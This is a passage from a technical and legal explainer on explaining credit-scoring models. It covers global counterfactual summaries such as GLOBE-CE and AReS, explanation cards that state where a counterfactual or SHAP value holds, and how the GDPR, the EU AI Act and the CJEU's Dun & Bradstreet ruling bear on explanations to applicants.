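
The direction δ is the same for the whole group, and k is the smallest amount that gets each person approved. The three applicants would then each be told to save more by their own amount, at an average cost of 5.33. To find δ, GLOBE-CE samples many random directions, keeps the one that gets the most people approved, and tries up to 1,000 values of k for each person. Another version chooses three directions greedily.

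GLOBE-CE defines coverage as the share of refused people whose decision changes, and averages cost over those people only. Moving a feature by a tenth of its range or switching one category has a cost of 1. The table shows the results for neural networks.

| Dataset | AReS: coverage | AReS: cost | One direction: coverage | One direction: cost | Three directions: coverage | Three directions: cost |
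|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 51% | 2.3 | 66% | 1.5 | 70% | 1.5 |
| German credit | 73% | 1.6 | 85% | 1.2 | 90% | 1.1 |
| Credit card defaults | 7% | 1.0 | 98.5% | 1.3 | 100% | 1.1 |
| Home equity loans | 5% | 1.0 | 93% | 4.3 | 95% | 3.8 |

On home equity loans, AReS appears to offer changes with a much lower average cost, but that average includes only the 5% of people it helped, who may have been the closest to approval. A low average cost is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage. The comparison also puts AReS at a disadvantage, because it ran for about two to three hours on the two larger datasets without reaching a good result. A faster version by Ley and colleagues reached 99.8% coverage on credit card defaults, but with a cost of 4.2.

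### Trees and a method for every level

Kanamori and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanation trees in 2022, which group people with a decision tree and give everyone in the same leaf the same change. For the loan model, a tree could split at debts of 10. Applicants in the low-debt leaf could be told to save 5 more, which works for A, and those in the other leaf to save 5 more and pay off 5 of debt, which works for B. Every applicant gets exactly one suggestion, and anyone can see why. But the change is fixed within each leaf, so there is still a trade-off between coverage and the size of the change. According to Ley and colleagues, this method and AReS each took over three hours on the German credit data, which contain only 1,000 people.

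Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, treat explanations for one person, a group and a whole population as versions of one problem. Their method gives person n the changed input

x′_n = x_n + k_n × d_g(n)

where g(n) is the person's group and d_g(n) is that group's direction. With one group, this is GLOBE-CE's formula, and with one group per person, it gives ordinary local counterfactuals. The search starts with as many directions as people. It then learns the groups, directions and amounts together, with a penalty that reduces the number of groups and another that keeps the results realistic.

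They compared their method with several others on the home equity data. Some numbers of groups are averages over repeated runs.

| Method | Groups | Decisions changed | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues, one direction | 1 | 100% | 0.36 |
| GLOBE-CE | 1 | 100% | 0.52 |
| GLANCE, one group | 1 | 97% | 0.68 |
| GLANCE, several groups | 10 | 95% | 1.00 |
| Furman and colleagues, several groups | 17 | 100% | 0.48 |
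| T-CREx, a tree-based method | 27 | 94% | 0.07 |
| Furman and colleagues, one per person | – | 100% | 0.47 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | – | 100% | 0.16 |

In principle, adding groups should never make the changes longer, since several groups could share one direction. But GLANCE's changes were longer with ten groups than with one, and those of Furman and colleagues were longer with 17. The search used by Furman and colleagues gives far more weight to valid and realistic results than to short changes. T-CREx's distance of 0.07 is also odd, because it is less than half the distance that Wachter's method found when it treated each person separately. Either Wachter's method missed much closer counterfactuals or the distances aren't fully comparable.

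A single direction can also fail completely. In a test of changing how a model classified images of handwritten digits, GLOBE-CE's direction changed none of the decisions, while the method of Furman and colleagues changed all of them with about three groups.

### Molecules, social networks and time series

Later methods for other kinds of data involve the same trade-off between covering more cases, making smaller changes and keeping the summary short. In *COMRECGC*, Fournier and Medya (2025) explain models that classify graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds, by looking for changes that many molecules share. For example, removing a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) changed the classification of several molecules from "mutagenic" to "not mutagenic".

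A summary of ten shared changes covered 39% of the molecules classified as mutagenic, and a summary of 100 covered 52%. On a dataset about activity against HIV, the figures were 15% and 35%. These percentages depend on how similar two changes must be to count as the same. Fournier and Medya note that a looser limit gives better summaries but less precise insights.

The 63% guarantee applies when the candidate changes are already known. If the method must also choose a limited number of counterfactuals to derive those changes from, returns may not diminish, because one counterfactual may become useful only after another has been chosen. The guarantee then falls to 1 − e^(−1/R) for R shared changes, or about 1% when R = 100, and it holds only under an extra condition.

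*GCFX* (Hu and Liu, 2026) selects whole molecules as counterfactuals instead of selecting changes. A molecule counts as covered if at least one of the 50 selected counterfactuals is close enough to it. On the mutagenicity data, the method covered 60% of molecules, compared with 53% for an older method, but its average distance was 0.19 rather than 0.15. The pattern was the same on two other molecular datasets. Unlike GLOBE-CE, *GCFX* averages the distance over all molecules, including uncovered ones, so a method can't improve its average by leaving difficult molecules uncovered.

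*GALACTIC* (Fragkathoulas, Palpanas and Psaroudaki, 2026) looks for changes that move a time series from the cluster an algorithm put it in to another one. It combines its competing goals into one number, the length in bits of a description of the data. Each chosen change adds bits, and larger or more complicated changes add more. Each series that no chosen change covers adds as many bits as the most complicated candidate change would, plus a small overhead. The method stops adding changes when another one would add more bits than it removes.

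On a dataset of car outlines, greedy selection covered 71% of series in 3 seconds, as many as an exhaustive search that took 107 seconds. The average change was 0.023 in size. A version that first chose changes within subgroups covered 59% with changes of 0.015, while an adapted GLOBE-CE covered 74% with changes of 0.056. The penalty for an uncovered series is a decision about how much leaving someone out matters, and a lender and its customers might well set it differently, although Fragkathoulas and colleagues present their objective as free of arbitrary weights.

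### Merging local rules

Local rules can also be merged into a surrogate for the whole model. GLocalX (Setzu and colleagues, 2021) starts with one rule per explained case and repeatedly tries to merge the two sets of rules that are most similar in the cases they cover. It replaces rules that give the same decision with a broader rule and trims the overlap between rules that conflict. It keeps a merge only if the gain in simplicity justifies any loss of agreement with the model.

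The loan model shows what a merge can do. Both of these rules are always true:

- "We refuse anyone with income below 35 and savings below 7.5."
- "We refuse anyone with income below 40 and savings below 5."

The smallest single box that contains both rules is "income below 40 and savings below 7.5". In the population used earlier, the two rules together cover 17.2% of applicants and the merged rule covers 18.75%. The two original rules are true, but the merged rule is false because the lender approves a quarter of the applicants it adds. One of those approved has an income of 39, savings of 7 and debts of 5, and scores 53. The merged rule is still right about 97.9% of the applicants it covers, so a test of overall accuracy would barely detect the error.

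### What a summary loses

The lender can catch such errors by running the model once on each applicant's changed file before sending the advice. For example, "save 9 more" would be bad advice for someone with an income of 20, savings of 14 and debts of 5. They need to save only 1 more, and saving 9 would trigger the 60-point penalty. A summary can therefore be useful to an auditor even if nobody should send it to applicants unchecked. Rawal and Lakkaraju designed AReS mainly for people deciding whether to deploy a model.

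High coverage of a sample doesn't guarantee high coverage of the population. Tian and Srivastava (2026), in *Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs*, modelled suicide risk in a network of 241 military personnel. Eight rules covered all 51 people whom the model rated as at risk, but the rules came from those same people's counterfactuals. Even if the rules had come from other data and covered 51 new people, they could still miss up to 5.7% of the population, at 95% confidence. Testing the rules on cases not used to build them would give a fairer estimate of their coverage.

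Some of the eight rules also contradicted each other. Higher job satisfaction lowered the predicted risk for some people, while lower satisfaction, together with a change in career plans, lowered it for others. Averaging over everyone could have cancelled out these effects, so keeping the contradictory rules was more honest. Tian and Srivastava caution that perhaps none of the rules is causal, and suggest them as hypotheses for further study.

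Average costs hide which people face higher costs. On the German credit data, one GLOBE-CE direction covered 93.9% of refused people at an average cost of 1.12, but the cost was 1.00 for the first 81.2% and 1.95 for the last 10.2%. Ley and colleagues chart how many people each added rule helps and at what cost. Such counts can reverse a conclusion about fairness. In one of their test models, 90% of the rejected women could get approved with a change that cost 1, while 90% of the rejected men needed a different change that cost 2. The second change cost women 3, so the model would look unfair to women if we compared only the costs of that change. Seven of the eight participants who saw GLOBE-CE's explanation described the model's bias correctly, compared with none of the eight who saw AReS's rules.

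A short summary can easily miss small groups, because greedy selection first adds the changes that help the most people. AReS lets the auditor request rules for a particular subgroup, but the auditor has to know which subgroup to ask about.

Listing the uncovered cases helps when the auditor doesn't know whether the summary or the model is responsible for them. In the example with ten applicants, a summary made up of "save more" and "earn more" should state that neither change helps applicants 9 and 10. The auditor can then search for a counterfactual for each of them separately. If the search finds one within the limit on how large a change can be, such as "owe less", the summary was too short. If an exhaustive search finds none, the model gives that applicant no way to change the decision within the limit. Ley and colleagues attribute the moderate coverage on the reoffending data to some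 people being in this position.

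## Information that makes a local explanation more useful

An auditor can collect more explanations, but an applicant usually gets only one, so the lender has to add whatever else the applicant needs to know. Günther and colleagues propose attaching an explanation card, a short text that sets out where the explanation holds and which conclusions it doesn't support. The idea is based on the "model cards" and "datasheets" that some developers publish about whole models and datasets, but each explanation card covers a single explanation. The lender, who can query the model, works out the explanation's limits so that the applicant doesn't have to guess them.

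### Three things applicants assume

In Günther and colleagues' example, the bank advises the applicant, who has $4,000 in her account, to raise her balance to $14,000. She might plan to get a raise, save $5,000 a year and reapply in two years. That plan works only if two things are true, and she may well believe a third.

1. **More of the change also works.** If $14,000 is enough, so is $16,000.
2. **Small changes elsewhere do no harm.** The advice still holds when she is two years older and earns a little more.
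3. **Similar people get the same advice.** Others of her age and income would also need about $10,000 more.

Each assumption has a formal version, and the last two are the kinds of stability introduced earlier. Let x₀ be the refused applicant, x_C the counterfactual and t the approval threshold.

- Monotonicity: a set of approved inputs that contains x_C is monotonically increasing in feature j if raising j by any amount, from any input in the set, keeps the score at t or above.
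- Stability of the counterfactual: x_C lies inside a box in which f(x) ≥ t everywhere.
- Stability around the input: x₀ lies inside a box in which f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) everywhere, so the same change works for everyone in it.

A box can be infinitely long along a feature, which leaves that feature unrestricted. For applicant A, "savings of 10" is monotone in income but not in savings, because the lender refuses A at savings of 31.

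The earlier theorems show that a counterfactual is informative if it has either kind of stability and uninformative if it has neither. They cover all continuous functions with values between 0 and 1. In the coin-flip test, requiring such a function to approve x_C doesn't affect how well it can match the flips at n random inputs. A stable box can make the match worse, because all n inputs may fall inside it when every flip sets a low score as the target, and no function consistent with the explanation can score below t there.

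Monotonicity of the single point x_C doesn't help, because it fixes the decision along a line that starts at x_C, and random inputs almost never land on that line.

Monotonicity is more useful to the person who receives the explanation than this result suggests. As A saves, A's file changes in exactly the direction that monotonicity covers, so knowing that "any amount above this is also enough" would help A a lot.

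### A card from German credit data

Günther and colleagues trained a decision tree on the South German Credit dataset and wrote a card for one refused applicant. The card contains the following, with amounts in Deutsche Marks (DM):

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision and counterfactual | Refused for lack of savings; open a savings account and save 100 DM |
| Where the advice holds | Savings above 100 DM and no checking account; housing and other credits make no difference |
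| Caveat | Changes in job, number of dependants and other features may alter the decision |
| Similar applicants | People under 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 DM get the same refusal and the same advice |

No applicant would guess the condition about the checking account. It seems natural to open one at the same time as the savings account, but an applicant who did so would lose the guarantee.

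Such a card is easy to write for a decision tree. Each step on the path to a leaf is a condition like "savings above 9", so the leaf that contains the counterfactual is a box of approved inputs. To find similar applicants, the researchers shift this box back by the recommended change and keep the part that overlaps with the applicant's own leaf. Suppose that, among people with debts of at most 10, a tree approves those with savings above 9 and refuses the rest. If the advice is to save 6 more, the shifted box starts at savings of 3, so the same advice works for everyone with savings above 3 and up to 9, and debts of at most 10.

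The German card still doesn't tell a 26-year-old whether the advice will apply when they turn 27, because age appears only in the row about similar applicants. The researchers limited the regions to features that a person might change, which is presumably why they left out age, but people get older anyway. The researchers' own example of a change that an applicant expects to be harmless was growing two years older.

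A second card, for a tree that predicts incomes in California, shows what happens when monotonicity fails. Its recommendation for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours. The guarantee still holds if the person works more than 32 hours, but not if their education goes beyond a master's.

### A card for applicant A

The loan model is simple enough for the lender to write an exact card.

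> We refused your application. With savings of £10,000, we would have approved it. Any savings from £10,000 to £30,000 would be enough, as long as your income is at least £30,000 and your debts are at most £10,000. At your present income, we would refuse you again if your savings were above £30,000 but below £40,000. Savings of £10,000 will not be enough if your income falls below £30,000, or if your debts rise above £10,000 and your income does not rise to at least £45,000. We also refuse applicants with incomes of £30,000 to £33,000, savings of £5,000 to £8,000 and debts of at most £10,000. Each of them could get the loan by saving £5,000 more.

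The words "at least" in the second paragraph make the card apply to many more people. A card that guaranteed approval only "if your income stays at £30,000" would be just as true and nearly as useful to A, but it would cover almost nobody else. With "at least", the approved region holds 18.75% of the population used earlier, and the group in the last paragraph adds another 0.6%.

Savings of 10 is on the edge of the approved region, but the formal definition requires it to be inside. This doesn't affect whether the card is informative, since the proof needs only a region that contains some share of the population. But it would leave A no margin if anything went wrong. A lender that recommended savings of 12 instead could promise approval even if A's income fell to 26.

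The card would also have helped applicant B, who owes 15 and would have seen that the advice is for people who owe at most 10.

### The card for SHAP

For SHAP, Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's prediction of heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. The doctor can check how typical this is with a dependence plot, which shows many patients' SHAP values for age against their ages. Most patients of about 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1. The values rise with age, reaching zero at about 53, so the doctor might conclude that the same patient would have a higher predicted risk at 53.

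A plot of SHAP values for age shows only the values for that feature, but the SHAP values of the other features may also change when age changes. A patient's prediction can therefore fall even though the dots rise with age, as happens in one of the researchers' examples.

The card therefore adds the real changes in the prediction to the plot:

1. Find the 50 patients most similar to this one. The ranges of their features form a box.
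2. Plot their SHAP values for feature j, with a fitted line.
3. For each patient i, vary feature j within the box and run the model. Shift the resulting curve so that it passes through the patient's own dot: c_i(v) = f(v, r_i) − f(x_i) + Φ_j(x_i), where Φ_j(x_i) is the SHAP value.
4. At each value v, mark the highest and the lowest of these curves with dotted lines. The two lines form an envelope.

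An example with two people from the loan model shows how to read the plot. With the same reference applicant as before (income 30, savings 25, debts 15), the SHAP value for savings is −25 for A and −10 for B. At savings of 25, A's shifted curve is at 15 and B's is at 0, so the envelope there runs from 0 to 15. A's dot is at −25, so the envelope implies that changing A's savings to 25 would raise A's score by between 25 and 40 points. The true rise is 40. For B, the envelope gives a rise of between 10 and 25, and the true rise is 10. A wide envelope means that the same change in savings has very different effects on different people.

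In the published example, a boosted-tree model gives the patient a score of 0.565 and classifies him as sick. The box is limited to men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol between 157 and 325, among other conditions. The envelope for age is narrow, so the doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to how age affects the prediction. Around another patient, the envelope for the same model was so wide that the plot couldn't be used this way. A card stops the doctor from relying on such an explanation, although it can't repair it.

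A related theorem links readable SHAP plots to additive models. Suppose that, within the region, the variance in each SHAP value that its own feature doesn't explain is at most ε on average. Then some additive model matches f there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With 10 features and ε = 0.0001, the mean squared error is at most 0.01, which is a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 in the score.

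The formal threshold for informative SHAP values is very low. For scores between 0 and 1, SHAP values meet it if the amounts by which they can vary in the region add up to less than f(x₀) or less than 1 − f(x₀). If the patient's score is 0.4 and the amounts add up to 0.59, the explanation counts as informative, although it rules out only scores above 0.99. The doctor therefore needs the numbers rather than a label such as "informative".

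The envelope comes from 50 patients, so another patient in the same box could fall outside it. A doctor who cares about only one patient would do better with that patient's own feature-variation curve, which is exact and easier to read. Günther and colleagues concede that cards for SHAP are more technical than cards for counterfactuals, and they leave future studies to test whether either kind prevents misunderstandings.

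### Ranges, interactive tools and better-behaved models

Other researchers build the region into the explanation from the start. *Local and Regional Counterfactual Rules* (2022) replaces the single changed input with a box, which gives a range of values for each feature that has to change. The method favours boxes that people who share the applicant's other characteristics are likely to fall into. Neighbouring applicants often get overlapping boxes, so the method also merges these boxes into rules for a whole region.

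The evidence that ranges help people is mixed. Günther and colleagues cite *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) as proof that regions are easier to understand than single points. But in the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, people who saw ranges were no better at predicting the model's output than people who saw no explanation. VanNostrand and colleagues also found that their participants had an unmet need for justification. Applicants can learn from a range how far the advice extends, but many also want to know why the lender cares about savings.

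Applicants can also explore the model themselves. *Counterfactual Explanation Analytics* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a web dashboard for a loan scenario in which people compare several options and work out a plan that suits them. Such a tool would have helped A with the job that requires a car. A could have entered an income of 40 and debts of 12, seen the refusal and bought a cheaper car. However, people learn only about the combinations they think of trying. Someone who tries savings of 10, 20 and 30 will see three approvals and probably stop before reaching 31. It may be best to provide both a card that lists the limits and a tool for trying combinations near them. Lenders will worry that outsiders could use the tool to copy the model, though capping the number of tries per applicant would make this much slower.

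Another aid helps the lender choose which features to mention. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) rates each feature by how likely the applicant is to get the desired decision by changing that feature alone, within the limits of what they can do. Suppose A and B could each raise their savings or their income to any amount up to 50, or pay off any part of their debts, with every amount equally likely.

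| Feature changed | Share of changes that get A approved | Share of changes that get B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 67% | 0% |
| Income | 50% | 12.5% |
| Debts | 0% | 0% |

A letter telling B "your savings are too low" would be pointless, because no amount B could save would be enough on its own. The scores can also identify people who have no available way to reverse the decision and would otherwise waste years following advice that can't work. B isn't one of them, because saving 5 and paying off 5 of debt would reverse the decision, but scores for single features don't show this.

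A local explanation could also come with information about how the whole model works. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), counterfactuals helped people see what to change, but may have made them worse at predicting the model's decisions than having no explanation. The study suggests that counterfactuals draw attention to the features a person can change and away from everything else. Explanations of a transparent model helped with both tasks. The results were preliminary, so they only weakly support adding global information to a card.

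Finally, the lender can change the model so that the assumptions hold. In an additive model, a SHAP plot matches the real changes in the prediction. A lender can also require during training that the score never falls as savings rise, and common software for boosted trees has a setting for this. In the loan model, this would remove the 60-point penalty. A's card could then guarantee approval for any savings of at least 10, with no upper limit. Such restrictions make the model less accurate if they rule out a real relationship. No sensible lender would want to keep that penalty, but the earlier comparison of CALM with XGBoost shows that removing all interactions can make a model much less accurate.

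### Who can guarantee a region

Only someone with access to the model can write a card, and the effort depends on the type of model. For a single decision tree, the lender reads the region off a leaf. In a random forest, an input belongs to one leaf in every tree, and the overlap of these leaves is a box in which the forest's output can't change. With 100 trees of depth 10, up to 1,000 conditions restrict that box, so it is often too small to be worth stating. Larger regions usually exist, but proving that one contains no exceptions can take impractically long, as it can for large neural networks. Günther and colleagues based their counterfactual cards on a single tree, so their examples don't show that the method works for the models where it is most needed.

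Testing a region takes much less computation than proving it. If the model approves all of 2,995 random inputs from the region, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the inputs in the region are exceptions. The number of inputs needed doesn't depend on how many features the model has. Testing a region for each of 10,000 refused applicants takes about 30 million queries, or under a minute at a million queries a second. Finding good regions to test takes more work, and the lender has to start again whenever it retrains the model.

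Testing can miss narrow ranges where the explanation is wrong. If A's card gave the upper limit for savings as £30,010 instead of £30,000, about 0.05% of the range would be wrong with A's income held fixed, and the test would miss the error 22% of the time. A lender that relies on sampling should therefore give the error rate, or at least avoid the word "guarantee".

### Access for auditors

A card is still the lender's own account of its model. Applicant A can't check a statement about a fifth of all applicants and would notice that it was false only after a failed application. An auditor with access to the model can check the statement with the same 2,995 queries. This is another advantage of naming a region, because a claim can't be tested unless its limits are stated.

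Access also avoids the commercial objections to disclosure, because an auditor can work under a duty of secrecy. European law already gives some authorities such access. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their tasks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act so that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and can appoint independent auditors. These powers cover only the systems that the AI Office supervises, such as those built into very large online platforms. A national authority would normally supervise an ordinary bank's loan model.

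### What European law requires

Three provisions matter most for someone like A.

| Provision | Who owes the explanation | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for a fully automated decision | The person concerned | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system | The organisation that uses it | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I |
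| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | The person affected | 2 August 2026 |

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later disclosed a score to her that suggested her credit was very good, and told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight.

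The expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted much more: CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. Those intervals resemble the regions on an explanation card. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

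The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their case. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The description must be concise and in plain language, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

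In one paragraph of the judgment, the court wrote that the Vienna judges "could" decide that it is clear enough to tell CK "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have changed the outcome. This wording permits counterfactual explanations but does not require them. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU likewise wrote that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

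A company can't refuse access simply by pointing to trade secrets. It has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

Article 13 of the AI Act covers the earlier step, between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for that organisation to interpret its output and "use it appropriately". This matters to applicants because a bank that buys its loan model may be unable to write a card without the vendor's help. The National Law Review reports that the AI Omnibus moved the date when the requirements apply to credit assessment and some other uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

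Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The corresponding GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions. According to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, Article 86 also covers decisions that an organisation based mainly on the system's output. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

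The AI Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, so it still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But it may have little effect before December 2027. Under Article 111(2) as amended, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exempts today's loan models from Article 86 as well. A rejected applicant could reply that the legislators deliberately left Article 86's date unchanged and can't have meant to deprive it of effect, and the wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

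The GDPR right could change too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect.

### Whether a bare counterfactual is enough

Suppose the lender sends A only one sentence: "With savings of £10,000, we would have approved your application." One objection is that the court requires that people understand which of their data the lender used, and this sentence shows that savings counted but not that debts did. Suppose an applicant has an income of 40, savings of 5 and debts of 5, which give a score of exactly 50, enough for approval. The lender has recorded the debts as 15 by mistake, so it calculates a score of 42.5 and refuses. The explanation "With savings of 20, you would have been approved" is true of the recorded file, but it gives the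 applicant no reason to check the debts. Yet the CJEU held that the main purpose of the right is to let people contest such decisions effectively.

Günther and colleagues similarly argue that, under the AI Act, an organisation can't interpret an output and use it appropriately if the explanation invites false conclusions, as a single SHAP value does. As one possible way to comply, they suggest that vendors supply cards under Article 13 and that lenders use these to write the explanations they must give under Article 86. Much will depend on the technical standards that European standards bodies are still drafting, because a company that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply.

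The judgment gives good support to the opposing reading. The court said that information about variations could be sufficient, and it insisted on brevity, which a card for a model with 50 features might not achieve. The right also belongs to one person and concerns one decision, so it does not oblige the lender to tell A how it treats others. Applicants could look for the mistaken debts by using their separate GDPR right to a copy of their data, which the court pointed out covers checking the data for errors. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the closest one, and giving several would make it more likely that one of them mentions debts.

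This reading is persuasive about similar applicants, because a duty to include the last paragraph of A's card would be hard to derive from any of the three provisions. It is much less persuasive about the limits on A's own advice. "The extent to which a variation" would change the result more naturally means a range than a single point, and for A that range ends at savings of 30 and depends on debts staying at or below 10. A lender that knows these limits and omits them has told A about one variation but little about its extent.
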